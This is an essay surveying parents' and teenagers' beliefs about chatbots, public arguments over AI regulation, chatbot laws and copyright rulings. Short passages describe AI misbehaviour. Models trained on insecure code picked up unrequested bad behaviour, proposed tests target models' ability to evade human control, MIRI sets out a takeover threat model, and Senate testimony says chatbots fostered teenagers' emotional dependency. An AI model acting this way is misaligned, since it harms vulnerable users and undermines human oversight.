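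Some parents who would refuse emotional use might still like a warm chatbot. *I am here for you* (2025) asked adolescents and parents to choose between a "relational" chatbot, which talks like a friend, and a "transparent" one, which is open about being a machine. Among adolescents, 67 per cent preferred the relational style and 14 per cent the transparent one. Among parents, the figures were 53 and 29 per cent. More than half of these parents had used a companion app themselves, so they were probably not typical. Their answers also show only which style they preferred, not what they would allow at home.

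### Personal data

Most of the parents Yu and colleagues interviewed thought that AI companies collect conversations, details about the user and browsing history. The mother who believed in fact-checking asked ChatGPT to plan a trip to Kentucky. When the suggestions matched her interests, she inferred that it had used her searches and bookmarks. It might instead have drawn on what she typed, or named attractions that many visitors like.

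Parents trusted themselves to keep addresses and financial details out of a chat, but feared that a child would reveal a school's name, a health problem or a parent's job. According to Yu and colleagues, parents thought less about the secrets a child might tell a chatbot that felt like a friend. Teenagers worried that other people might use their names or pictures to make a chatbot or a meme, a concern that parents tended to miss.

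Worry did not always lead to a ban. One father did not object to data collection, because he wanted a personalised service for himself and his children, but he wanted parents to be able to opt out. These interviews show what parents feared, but not how many households have a rule about what a child may type.

### Parents' and children's accounts

Children seem to know more than their parents about how children use chatbots, but not necessarily about how chatbots work. The teenagers Yu and colleagues interviewed had two main theories. Some shared their parents' search-engine theory, and others imagined a vast database of stored questions and answers. Their experience set them apart from their parents. Many had used Character.AI, where people talk to invented or famous characters, and some had made their own characters, while most parents thought their children used only ChatGPT or no chatbot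 at all.

Younger children may attribute more to a chatbot. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025), 23 children rated a chatbot's perceptual abilities and knowledge above 4 out of 5 on average, though they rated their parents higher. Only two had used an AI chatbot before. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that advises families on technology, reported in 2026 that a quarter of children who had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI sometimes felt it understood them better than most people.

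National surveys mainly compare what parents and teenagers say about teenagers' chatbot use. In the Pew survey, 64 per cent of teenagers said they used chatbots, while 51 per cent of parents said their teenager did. The gap doesn't prove that any parent was wrong, because 28 per cent of parents said they weren't sure.

An earlier Common Sense Media survey found clearer mistakes among parents. It covered 1,045 parents and 1,045 teenagers between March and May 2024, according to Axios' *Teens embrace genAI, but parents are out of the loop* (2024). Deseret News' *Teens use AI more than parents think* (2024) reports that 23 per cent of parents wrongly thought their child did not use AI and 39 per cent were unsure. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told a US Senate hearing in September 2025 that only 37 per cent of parents knew their child used it. These figures add up to 99 per cent, so they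 probably all describe parents whose teenagers had used AI.

Torney combined the 37 per cent with the finding that three in four teenagers had used AI companions, and a senator repeated the two figures together. This made it sound as if most parents of teenagers who used companions didn't know that they did. But the companion figure came from a different survey, of teenagers in 2025, and the parent figure was about AI in general. The definition of a companion was also broad. A presentation by Robb, a co-author of the survey, shows that it excluded homework helpers but included AI that teenagers could "chat about your day" with. Pew found that only 16 per cent of teenagers had used chatbots for casual conversation, and much of the gap between that and three in four probably comes from the wording.

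Teenagers mentioned emotional support as a benefit in 27 per cent of their Reddit posts and parents in 5 per cent, which suggests that parents miss this use. Parents raised sexual or otherwise age-inappropriate content as a risk in 47 per cent of their posts, and teenagers in 6 per cent. The two groups mentioned attachment and dependence about equally often, in 16 per cent of parents' posts and 19 per cent of teenagers'.

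Berkane and colleagues argue that parents notice what leaves a trace, such as late nights or explicit messages, and overlook quiet conversations about ordinary troubles. This is plausible, but the researchers did not match parents with their own children, and some parents wrote about much younger children. Parents who post because of a crisis also have little reason to list benefits.

### What parents told the Senate

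The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) records the testimony of three parents at the September 2025 hearing. Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia had each lost a son to suicide. The third, who testified as Jane Doe, had a son in residential treatment. All three had sued the companies involved, and they testified in part about what parents had thought the products were.

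Raine said that his family had believed ChatGPT "was a study tool" and that its dangers "were not on our radar whatsoever". In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers from the following month, Raine (2025) contended that ChatGPT is designed to build emotional dependency and wrote that he and his wife would never have let their son use it had they known.

According to Raine, his son began by using ChatGPT for schoolwork, so "study tool" was a fair description at first, but it was a poor guide to what else the product would do. A general-purpose chatbot answers personal messages in the same window as maths questions, so no new app appears on the phone when the use changes. An explanation of next-word prediction would not, by itself, have warned a parent of this.

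Doe mistakenly trusted an app store rating that listed Character.AI as suitable from age 12. The family also had screen-time limits and parental controls. Doe said they would have been more cautious had they known the rating was unreliable. She also recalled a psychologist telling the family that this was only a chatbot and wasn't real. Someone can be right that a chatbot is not a person and still underestimate its effect on a child. Garcia said many parents and doctors did not even know companion apps existed.

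This testimony shows how a parent's belief about a chatbot can prove wrong, but it doesn't show how common the belief is or how often it proves wrong. The senators heard from these families because their children had come to harm. Families who also thought of ChatGPT as a study tool and came to no harm had no reason to testify. To test whether such beliefs affect rules, researchers could ask a large sample of parents what they think a homework chatbot would do if their child began to confide in it, and what they let their child do with chatbots. They could also explain to a randomly chosen half what the chatbot would do, and check months later whether those parents had changed their rules more often than the others.

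### Parents who work in technology

None of these findings separates parents who work in technology from other parents, so they can't show whether building software changes the rules parents set at home. The closest evidence concerns a few parents whom Yu and colleagues describe as more "tech-savvy", though the study's list of participants doesn't give their jobs. These parents discovered parental controls while choosing a home router and used them to block categories of websites and review browsing on every device. A router can block a companion site on the home network, but on a site the parent allows, it can't block confessions while letting homework questions through.

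Deseret News reports that parents who had used AI themselves were more likely to expect it to have a positive effect, but parents who use AI do not necessarily work in the industry. A good study would compare parents who work in technology with other parents of similar income, because a difference between the two groups might otherwise only reflect their pay. McClain and colleagues found that 83 per cent of parents in households earning at least $75,000 a year were comfortable with a teenager using a chatbot to search for information, against about 70 per cent of those in households earning less.

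## Public arguments about regulation

Legislators have to set rules for chatbots while people disagree about what a chatbot is, and much of the public debate treats that disagreement as central. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) introduced an interview with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan by asking whether AI is an "alien mind", a new species or something more normal. In September 2026 President Trump urged the UN General Assembly to call AI "super intelligence". Sinha (2026) replied in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that such terms distort how people understand the technology and derail law and policy.

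A new name doesn't always change policy. Trump ordered federal agencies to use a new name for AI, but the law firm Arnold & Porter noted in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged. Theories of AI also influence policy less than the debate suggests, because people's arguments also depend on premises about harm, control and enforcement that they often leave unstated. As a result, people with nearly the same theory want opposite laws, and the same law sometimes has supporters with opposite theories.

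### Four theories and four policies

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, made a deflationary case against restricting AI, calling it "math – code – computers" that people build, own, use and control. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna also take a deflationary view in *The AI Con* (2025), arguing that AI is much less than its sellers claim, but they want governments to act on the harm that automated systems already do and on the hype used to sell them.

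In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to have large effects, but over decades, and they want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to limit and recover from harm. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argue for an international halt to advanced AI development. They emphasise that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them.

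| Theory | Advocate | Premise the argument also needs | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is only mathematics | Andreessen | Software that wants nothing cannot do enough harm to justify limits on building it | Leave development to the market |
| A language model is only a parrot | Bender and Hanna | Companies sell it for work it does badly, and current rules don't protect the people this hurts | Regulate present harms and marketing |
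| AI is a normal technology | Narayanan and Kapoor | Defences can keep up with misuse, and governments can't stop the technology from spreading | Build resilience |
| AI is grown, not crafted | Yudkowsky and Soares | A system more capable than people would pursue aims nobody chose, and nobody could stop it | Halt development worldwide |

The first two theories are almost the same, and most of the disagreement between Andreessen and Bender is about companies. Andreessen trusts competition to make AI products useful, while Bender thinks companies profit by overselling them. A person could consistently accept Bender's account of language models and Andreessen's account of the market.

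Yudkowsky and Soares's theory doesn't determine policy either. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also described AI systems as more grown than built. He concluded that researchers should hurry to work out what happens inside the models, and that governments should help with transparency rules and chip export controls.

Opposite theories can also lead to the same policy. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, suggests that their policy conclusions may be right because AI is not normal. If attackers are about to gain unprecedented abilities, not slowing down the defenders is especially important.

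### "Math – code – computers"

Andreessen's argument about extinction, together with what it needs to support a policy, goes roughly like this:

1. AI is mathematics and code, running on computers that people own and control.
2. It is not alive, and evolution has not shaped it to fight for survival.
3. Only living things have goals.
4. So AI will never decide to kill anyone.
5. Only a system that might decide to kill people would justify restricting AI development.
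6. So governments should leave AI development alone.

Andreessen argues for the first four steps. The fifth is the missing premise.

The first step combines a fact about what AI is made of with a claim about who controls it. Computer worms are also code that people wrote, but in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recall that worms spread through networks and caused billions of dollars of damage. People could explain that damage without supposing that worms wanted anything.

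The claim that only living things have goals depends on what "goal" means. If a goal is a felt desire, the claim may well be true. But if a goal is a tendency to act in ways that bring about some result, the claim is false, because a chess program acts to protect its king even though it feels nothing. The argument works only if readers accept the claim under the first meaning and then apply it under the second.

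The writer Alan Jacobs noticed a related shift when he annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay. Andreessen first describes AI as "a computer program like any other" and soon describes it as a tutor with infinite patience, compassion and even a machine version of love. Jacobs calls this a bait and switch. Andreessen could fairly answer that an infinitely patient tutor is just a program that never gets irritable. But if a program can behave compassionately without feeling anything, it doesn't need malice to behave dangerously.

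The missing premise is the weakest part. Andreessen's own essay lists four other risks: damage to society, lost jobs, inequality and bad people using AI to do bad things. None of them requires AI to want anything. Much of the case against regulation rests on a different argument, about "Baptists" and "Bootleggers". In American alcohol prohibition, sincere reformers gave cover to criminals who profited from the ban. Andreessen expects people sincerely worried about AI to give the same cover to large companies that want rules their smaller competitors can't afford. That is a serious objection to some proposals, but it doesn't depend on AI being mathematics, because large companies would have the same incentive if AI were conscious.

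In 2023 Andreessen argued that the free market should decide AI's future, according to a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*. The firm's later *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* calls on Congress to clarify that existing criminal, civil rights and consumer laws apply when people use AI, to protect children, and to require disclosure of basic facts about the more powerful models. It also suggests that a federal office test models for national security capabilities, including "the ability to evade human control". Such tests would partly answer a question from Andreessen's 2023 essay, in which he called the idea of AI developing murderous motives a "superstitious handwave" and asked what testable hypothesis its believers could offer.

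The roadmap is the firm's, so it doesn't show that Andreessen himself has a new theory of AI. Either way, his political role has grown. CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* describes him as a member of the president's council of advisers on science and technology. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that he and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to a campaign network that wants one federal law to override state AI laws. The firm's roadmap is milder, since it would give Congress the lead on regulating how companies develop models but let states keep policing harmful uses.

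### "Grown, not crafted"

Soares used this phrase on the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction*, a podcast episode, to explain why current systems are unpredictable and hard to control. The argument from there to a halt needs several more steps:

1. Developers grow AI systems through training and do not design their inner workings piece by piece.
2. So developers can't reliably choose or check what a system will pursue.
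3. A system far more capable than people would pursue its aims at people's expense.
4. People would not get a second chance to correct it.
5. Any company or country that built one would put everyone at risk.
6. Governments can enforce a worldwide halt at an acceptable cost.
7. So they should agree on one.

The description of training is accurate, but the evidence that developers can't choose what a system will pursue is mixed. Models that Betley and colleagues trained to write insecure code picked up bad behaviour nobody had asked for, but in OpenAI's experiments a little further training reversed the effect.

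People have also controlled many things they grew. Farmers improved wheat for thousands of years without knowing about genes, because they could discard a bad crop and plant again. So the argument depends less on the word "grown" than on the claim that there would be no second chance. The fact that AI systems are grown is a reason to test carefully if developers can catch a dangerous system in testing and retrain it, but a much better reason to stop if they could not recover from the first serious failure. Knowing how training works does not settle which is true, and the experts in Field's survey were divided over whether advanced AI would develop drives for control.

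*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a report by MIRI researchers, describes what a halt might involve. Countries would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist, and ask how governments should respond even if the chance of extinction were "only" 10 per cent.

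Narayanan and Kapoor object to building policy on such numbers. An insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds of a hand, but nobody has a comparable set of past cases or a precise model for AI catastrophe. They add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their objection is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but a government that decides against a halt is also judging the risk, even if it never writes down a number. Their better answer is to prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

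Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that anyone could enforce a halt. The knowledge needed to train capable models is widespread, and training keeps getting cheaper. Control of nuclear weapons depends on enriched uranium, and they see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. The proposed agreement depends on large amounts of computing power being such a bottleneck, at least for now. This dispute is about chips and data centres, and people on either side could agree completely about what a neural network is.

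In its May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement, MIRI still calls catastrophe the most likely outcome of building superhuman AI with present methods. Yudkowsky would count only an effective treaty shutting AI down as success. He described anything less as "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death" in remarks reported in The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*.

### Parrots and normal technology

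In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) traces the term "artificial intelligence" to a 1956 summer project whose organisers needed a label that would appeal to a funder. Companies now apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate, match faces and generate text, which makes them sound like one technology. If Bender is right, a law about "AI" in general will treat very different products alike. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly object to laws that label a whole field, such as insurance, as high-risk, because an insurer might use AI to decide claims or only to read scanned forms.

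Few of the harms that Bender wants governments to address depend on the parrot theory. Police arrested a Palestinian man over a mistranslated post, and the arrest would have been just as wrong if the translation software had understood Arabic. The theory matters more to the complaint that companies market systems for work those systems can't do. That complaint is harder to sustain for mathematics and programming than it was a few years ago. But a company can mislead customers about even a very capable product, so rules on false advertising don't depend on the theory.

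Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as normal technology is compatible with such rules. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend scholarship, points out that their argument does not extend to laws about present harms such as deepfakes. Narayanan and Kapoor also support many rules. They sort resilience policies into four groups and expect three of them to help however AI develops. Policies in these three groups include protecting the free press and whistleblowers, giving government more technical expertise, and requiring companies to report harmful incidents.

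The fourth group is where the theory affects the choice of policy. It includes promoting competition and the release of models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor think these policies would help if AI is a normal technology, because more people could study the models and use them for defence. But they accept that the policies could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course.

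In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan separated two arguments that readers had treated as one. They expect AI to change the labour market slowly because organisations take time to adopt it, but they acknowledge that an attacker need not wait for any organisation to change. Their case for resilience against misuse depends on whether new capabilities help defenders more than attackers. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the argument about jobs but thinks the risks may justify stopping companies from selling some products. He can consistently hold both views, treating AI as normal in its effect on jobs but not in its risks.

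Of the four positions, this one has changed most openly. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI systems that improve themselves. By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, were starting a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards self-improving AI. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and are now more open to the possibility of sudden change, but their main recommendation is still to make resilience central to managing the risks.

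### Laws with a theory written into them

Several laws describe what a chatbot is. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers "companion chatbots" that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it isn't one. When the operator knows a user is a minor, it must by default repeat the reminder at least every three hours and suggest a break. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and people harmed by a violation can sue. New York has required similar reminders and crisis procedures since November 2025.

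The reminder "This is not a human" corrects only the mistaken belief that a person is typing, which few adults in the Searchlight survey seemed to hold. The regular users interviewed by Volpato and colleagues knew that they were talking to software and often felt close to it anyway. Users also don't learn from the reminder whether the chatbot checks its facts, stores the conversation or will detect that someone is in danger. The reminder may still help a young child, or interrupt a long session at a useful moment.

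Other parts of the California law depend less on what users believe. A procedure for suicidal users can help even someone who understands next-token prediction perfectly. The law also defines the chatbots it covers by what they can do, so a company probably can't avoid the definition just by describing its product as a homework aid. This matters for families like the Raines, who thought of ChatGPT as a study tool.

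People with very different views of AI can support disclosure. a16z proposes that companies tell minors that a chatbot is AI, is not a licensed professional and is not meant for emergencies, and that they give parents control over settings and hours. But it opposes blanket bans, and quotes California's governor, Gavin Newsom, on vetoing a bill that would have severely limited minors' access. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would go further by barring companies from offering AI companions to minors. It would also require chatbots to disclose that they are not human at the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes. Both sides agree that the chatbot is a machine but disagree about whether telling minors so is enough.

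In the United States, the states have done most of the regulating of AI. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were still waiting for concrete federal action, even on widely supported measures such as transparency and auditing. In November, Gage still listed a single federal law that would override state laws as one of the aims of the network that Andreessen helps fund.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for products that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. Providers would have to tell users that they are dealing with AI, watch for signs of dependence, prompt users to take a break after two hours, and have a person take over when someone talks of suicide. The drafters evidently assumed that a chatbot can harm people who know exactly what it is. This approach fits the interviews better than disclosure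 alone does, but companies would have to monitor users' emotions to detect emotional dependence. The draft also restricts political content, which goes beyond protecting lonely users.

Most laws on AI personhood don't depend on a theory of whether AI has a mind, although they appear to contain the strongest one of all. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed statutes that deny legal personhood to AI, animals, and natural features such as land and water. Many animals can plainly feel pain, so legislators who included AI were not necessarily claiming that it has no mind. Legal personhood doesn't require a mind either, since corporations are legal persons that can own property and sue.

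Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems "nonsentient", bar them from marrying, owning property or running companies, and place responsibility for harm on people such as owners and developers. The rule on responsibility would work without the declaration, just as a dog's owner can be liable for a bite even though the dog is sentient. If the bill passed and evidence about machine minds later changed, the declaration might be wrong while the liability rule could still be sensible.

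### What the public wants

Most Americans want more regulation whether or not they can describe how a chatbot works. In the Searchlight survey, 67 per cent worried more that the government would regulate AI too little, and 12 per cent that it would regulate too much. Only 28 per cent of the same sample chose the answer that a chatbot replies by predicting the next word. Even if all of them were among the 67 per cent, the other 39 per cent of the sample who worried more about too little regulation would be 54 per cent of the people who missed the question.

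These totals don't show whether people who chose the next-word answer had different views from everyone else, because anywhere from none to all of them could have been among the 67 per cent. To find out, an analyst would have to compare each person's two answers and then adjust for education, age and politics.

People's expectations about AI's effects are associated with their views on regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026. Of these, 65 per cent said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26 per cent about the right amount and 8 per cent too much.

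| Expected effect of AI on the country over ten years | Said the government had done too little |
|---|---|
| Very negative | 83% |
| Equally positive and negative | 57% |
| Very positive | 43% |

The most optimistic group contained only about 90 people, so the margin of error on its 43 per cent is about ten points. Still, a large minority of people who expect AI to do a great deal of good also want more rules. A 2026 Johns Hopkins poll likewise found support for rules among people who use AI every day, so familiarity with chatbots evidently doesn't make people oppose regulation.

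"Too little" is a vague answer, and many people who give it may not be thinking about chatbots' minds or mechanisms. In the Annenberg survey, 41 per cent of employed people worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI, and 49 per cent of all respondents opposed new data centres in their area. Gage reports that voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in 2026. She also describes a faction, the "AI Populists", whose concern is who controls AI, not the technology itself. A voter can hold that view, or object to a higher electricity bill, without any theory of how a language model works.

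The same elections give little evidence about which arguments persuade people. The network that Andreessen helped fund lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, while every candidate targeted by two populist groups lost. But most of those targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and as Gage warns, the effect of the money is hard to separate from that swing.

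### Whether metaphors change policy views

The best-known evidence that a metaphor can change policy views comes from research on crime. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report on rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Some versions described crime as a beast and others as a virus. Asked what the city should do, 71 per cent of those who read about a beast proposed more enforcement, such as extra police, compared with 54 per cent of those who read about a virus. Those who read about a virus were more likely to propose social reform. Most participants thought the crime statistics had influenced them, and very few mentioned the metaphor.

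Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers could not reproduce the effect in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They ran four experiments that included a version of the report with no metaphor, and in two of them they also asked for people's views before they read anything. Support for enforcement rose after reading, whichever version people saw, so reading about crime seems to have changed their views with or without a metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first study, and reported new experiments in which the metaphors still had an influence. If the effect exists, it is probably smaller and more dependent on circumstances than the original 17-point gap suggests.

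The failed replications are a reason for caution about claims like Sinha's. People who support more regulation after reading that AI is an alien mind might have done the same after reading an article about AI without that metaphor. In that case, a researcher who didn't test such an article for comparison would wrongly attribute their support to the metaphor.

Research on AI has mostly measured other outcomes. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2022), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues found that the name given to a decision-making system affected how complex people thought it was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it. Chen and colleagues' videos changed beliefs about models' minds but did not detectably change overall reliance, so it is risky to assume the videos would change votes.

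In a better test, researchers would give people the same facts about AI with different metaphors, or with none, and ask about specific policies before and after, since a metaphor might change support for a treaty but not for a label on chatbots. They should also ask about the missing premises, such as whether a company could correct a dangerous system after releasing it. If the word "grown" changes how people picture AI but not how they answer that question, there is little reason to expect it to change their view of a halt. The study would need roughly 1,400 people to read each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in support from 65 to 70 per cent.

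## Courts, journals and other rule-makers

In November 2025, a court in Munich ruled that two OpenAI models contained copies of German song lyrics. A week earlier, a judge in London had ruled that an image generator was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. Judges often have to describe what a model is when deciding a case, while people who argue about AI in public can leave that open. The description doesn't always affect the outcome. One test is whether the same side would still win under a more accurate description.

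### Lyrics in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known authors. *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, reports GEMA's argument that the models had memorised the lyrics and would reproduce large parts of them in response to simple requests. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* reports OpenAI's reply that its models did not store specific training data and that their parameters reflected what they had learned from the whole dataset. OpenAI also argued that users were responsible for whatever their prompts produced.

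The judges rejected OpenAI's account. They compared the original lyrics with the replies to simple prompts and treated the match as proof of memorisation. In a passage quoted by the legal site Mondaq, they noted that the probabilities of the memorised tokens were "often close to 100%". According to an editorial headnote in the official text, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a memorised lyric counts as a reproduction because it is physically fixed in the model and people can perceive it indirectly, through the output.

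GEMA could have won part of its case without the finding that the model contains the lyrics. The court found one reproduction in the model and another in the replies to users, as Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*. If the model had contained no copies, OpenAI could have dealt with the replies by adding a filter that blocks lyrics, which would leave the weights unchanged. But the court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, according to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, and that part of the order depends on the finding.

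A more accurate account would probably not have helped OpenAI. Models don't memorise most of their training text, but GEMA's claim concerned particular lyrics that the models reproduced largely word for word in response to simple prompts. The court's method of inferring memorisation from a matching reply works only if the chatbot hasn't searched the web, because otherwise the lyric may have come from a page in the context.

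*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post criticising the ruling, objects that the court treated statistical representations as if they were fixed copies. This is weak as a complaint about format, because a compressed music file is a copy even though nobody can read the song in its numbers. The post has a better argument about the European Union's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them by computer. The court accepted that the exception covers assembling a training corpus but refused to extend it to memorisation, and the post argues that this defeats the exception's purpose. That dispute is about what legislators intended, so a better description of neural networks would not settle it.

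### Photographs in London

The London case concerned the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued its developer, Stability AI, but dropped the claim about training after failing to show that any training had happened in the UK. Getty's narrower remaining claim was that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected it. Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case* quotes her describing Stable Diffusion as a model that "does not store or reproduce any copyright works".

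That is too strong as a statement about everything in Stable Diffusion's training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues recovered about a hundred of the model's training images almost exactly. But according to the law firm William Fry, Getty argued that making the weights would have infringed its copyright if Stability had done it in the UK. Getty did not argue that the model stored its photographs. Evidence of memorised images would not have rescued Getty's argument, but it could have supported a different one if Getty had been able to show that the model reproduced particular Getty photographs.

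The two courts therefore disagreed less about the technology than their results suggest. The Munich judges saw close matches for specific lyrics, while the claimant before Smith didn't allege storage. The cases also involved different kinds of model, so neither ruling is good evidence of what the other court would have decided.

Both disputes continued into 2026. HLC lists the OpenAI case as pending before Munich's higher regional court. In London, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal, and in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) she called the issue "a pure question of law". Getty has taken the case to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Tobitt (2025) reported in Press Gazette that Getty argues an infringing copy need not involve an actual copy. If Getty's reading prevails,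 a model could infringe copyright without containing any photographs, and the judge's description of the weights would no longer matter.

GEMA won again in Munich in July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno, over six songs including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". News reports differed on what the case was about. Rhein-Zeitung's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* (2026) named the storage of the songs as a central question, while *KI-Urteil* (2026), on the music site laut.de, said the decisive question was whether a company needs a licence to train on them. The order published by LG München I (2026) bars Suno from copying the songs in the United States to train a music model, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Such a ban can stand whether or not the finished model contains the songs. The ruling was not yet final when laut.de reported it.

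### How easily a copy has to come out

In the United States, more than a hundred lawsuits accuse generative AI companies of copyright infringement, but no court has decided whether a model is itself a copy. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, by the law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper, predicts that American courts will use a functional test, in which a model contains a copy of a work only if it is straightforward to get the work out. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these lawsuits, but had no clients as of July 2026.)

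Such a test turns "does the model contain it?" into a matter of degree. Suppose that a lyric is 200 tokens long, that the model gives each correct token the same probability, and that the software samples without adjusting the probabilities:

| Probability of each correct token | Chance of the whole lyric in one attempt | Average number of attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 82% | 1.2 |
| 99% | 13% | 7.5 |
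| 95% | 0.0035% | 28,500 |

All three probabilities could be described as close to 100 per cent, but only the first makes the complete lyric easy to obtain. Cooper and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1 per cent for passages from books, at which extracting a passage takes about a thousand attempts on average. Researchers can reasonably call such a passage memorised, but a judge might not call it straightforward to extract.

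The decoding method matters too. If the software always picks the most probable token, the lyric comes out on every attempt, even at a probability of 95 per cent. The same weights could therefore count as a copy in one product and not in another. Lemley and Cooper find the functional test unsatisfying as policy but think it is the most likely result under current law.

### Reading, training and searching

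In *Bartz v Anthropic*, authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. Under American fair-use law, courts consider, among other factors, how a use affects the market for the original. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use. He dismissed the authors' fear of competing books by comparing it to a complaint that "training schoolchildren to write well" would lead to competition.

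Two days later, in *Kadrey v Meta*, another judge in the same district, Vince Chhabria, called the comparison with schoolchildren an "inapt analogy", because one person can use a model to produce countless competing works with very little time or creativity, and no schoolchild can do that. He also ruled for the company, however, because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. Rejecting the analogy therefore did not by itself change who won, though it could in a case with better evidence.

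The comparison is weak mainly because of the scale at which models can write, not how they learn. A machine that learned to write exactly as a child does could still flood the market if a company ran a million copies of it. An argument about whether training resembles reading would therefore not address scale, which was the authors' concern.

Alsup also assumed, for the purposes of the ruling, that the trained models had kept compressed copies of the books. He still found the training to be fair use, partly because the authors did not allege that Claude had given infringing text to users. Alsup and the Munich judges worked from similar descriptions of the weights but reached opposite results, because the laws and the evidence about output differed. Alsup separately held that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated books, which did not depend on how the weights were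 described, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

A description of the system had a larger effect in *Like Company v Google*, the first generative AI case to reach the European Union's highest court. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, complained that Google had trained the models behind its Gemini chatbot on its articles and had reproduced the articles in replies. In November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar advised the court to separate the two complaints (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). According to the opinion, nothing suggested that Google had trained on these articles, and the relevant right covers only "online use" of a press publication, which includes fetching an article to answer a question but not training. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that a reply could infringe if it lets readers skip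 the article or if the system gets past a paywall, but that anyone may repeat facts.

The opinion's distinction between training and retrieval determines which of the company's complaints survives. A judge who thought that Gemini was a single thing that had absorbed the web, or that chatbots never retrieve anything, could not have drawn it. The opinion does not bind the court, and Szpunar described some of its views on training as provisional.

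The press release is less consistent about vocabulary. The Spanish version, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), puts "understand" and "trained" in quotation marks when introducing language models, but later refers to training without them. This looks like simplified drafting, since the recommendation doesn't depend on whether a model understands.

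### Who answers for a chatbot

In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly indicated that passengers could claim the reduction after travelling. Moffatt took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia. According to the tribunal, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In 2024 the tribunal rejected this, described the chatbot as "just a part of Air Canada's website", and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

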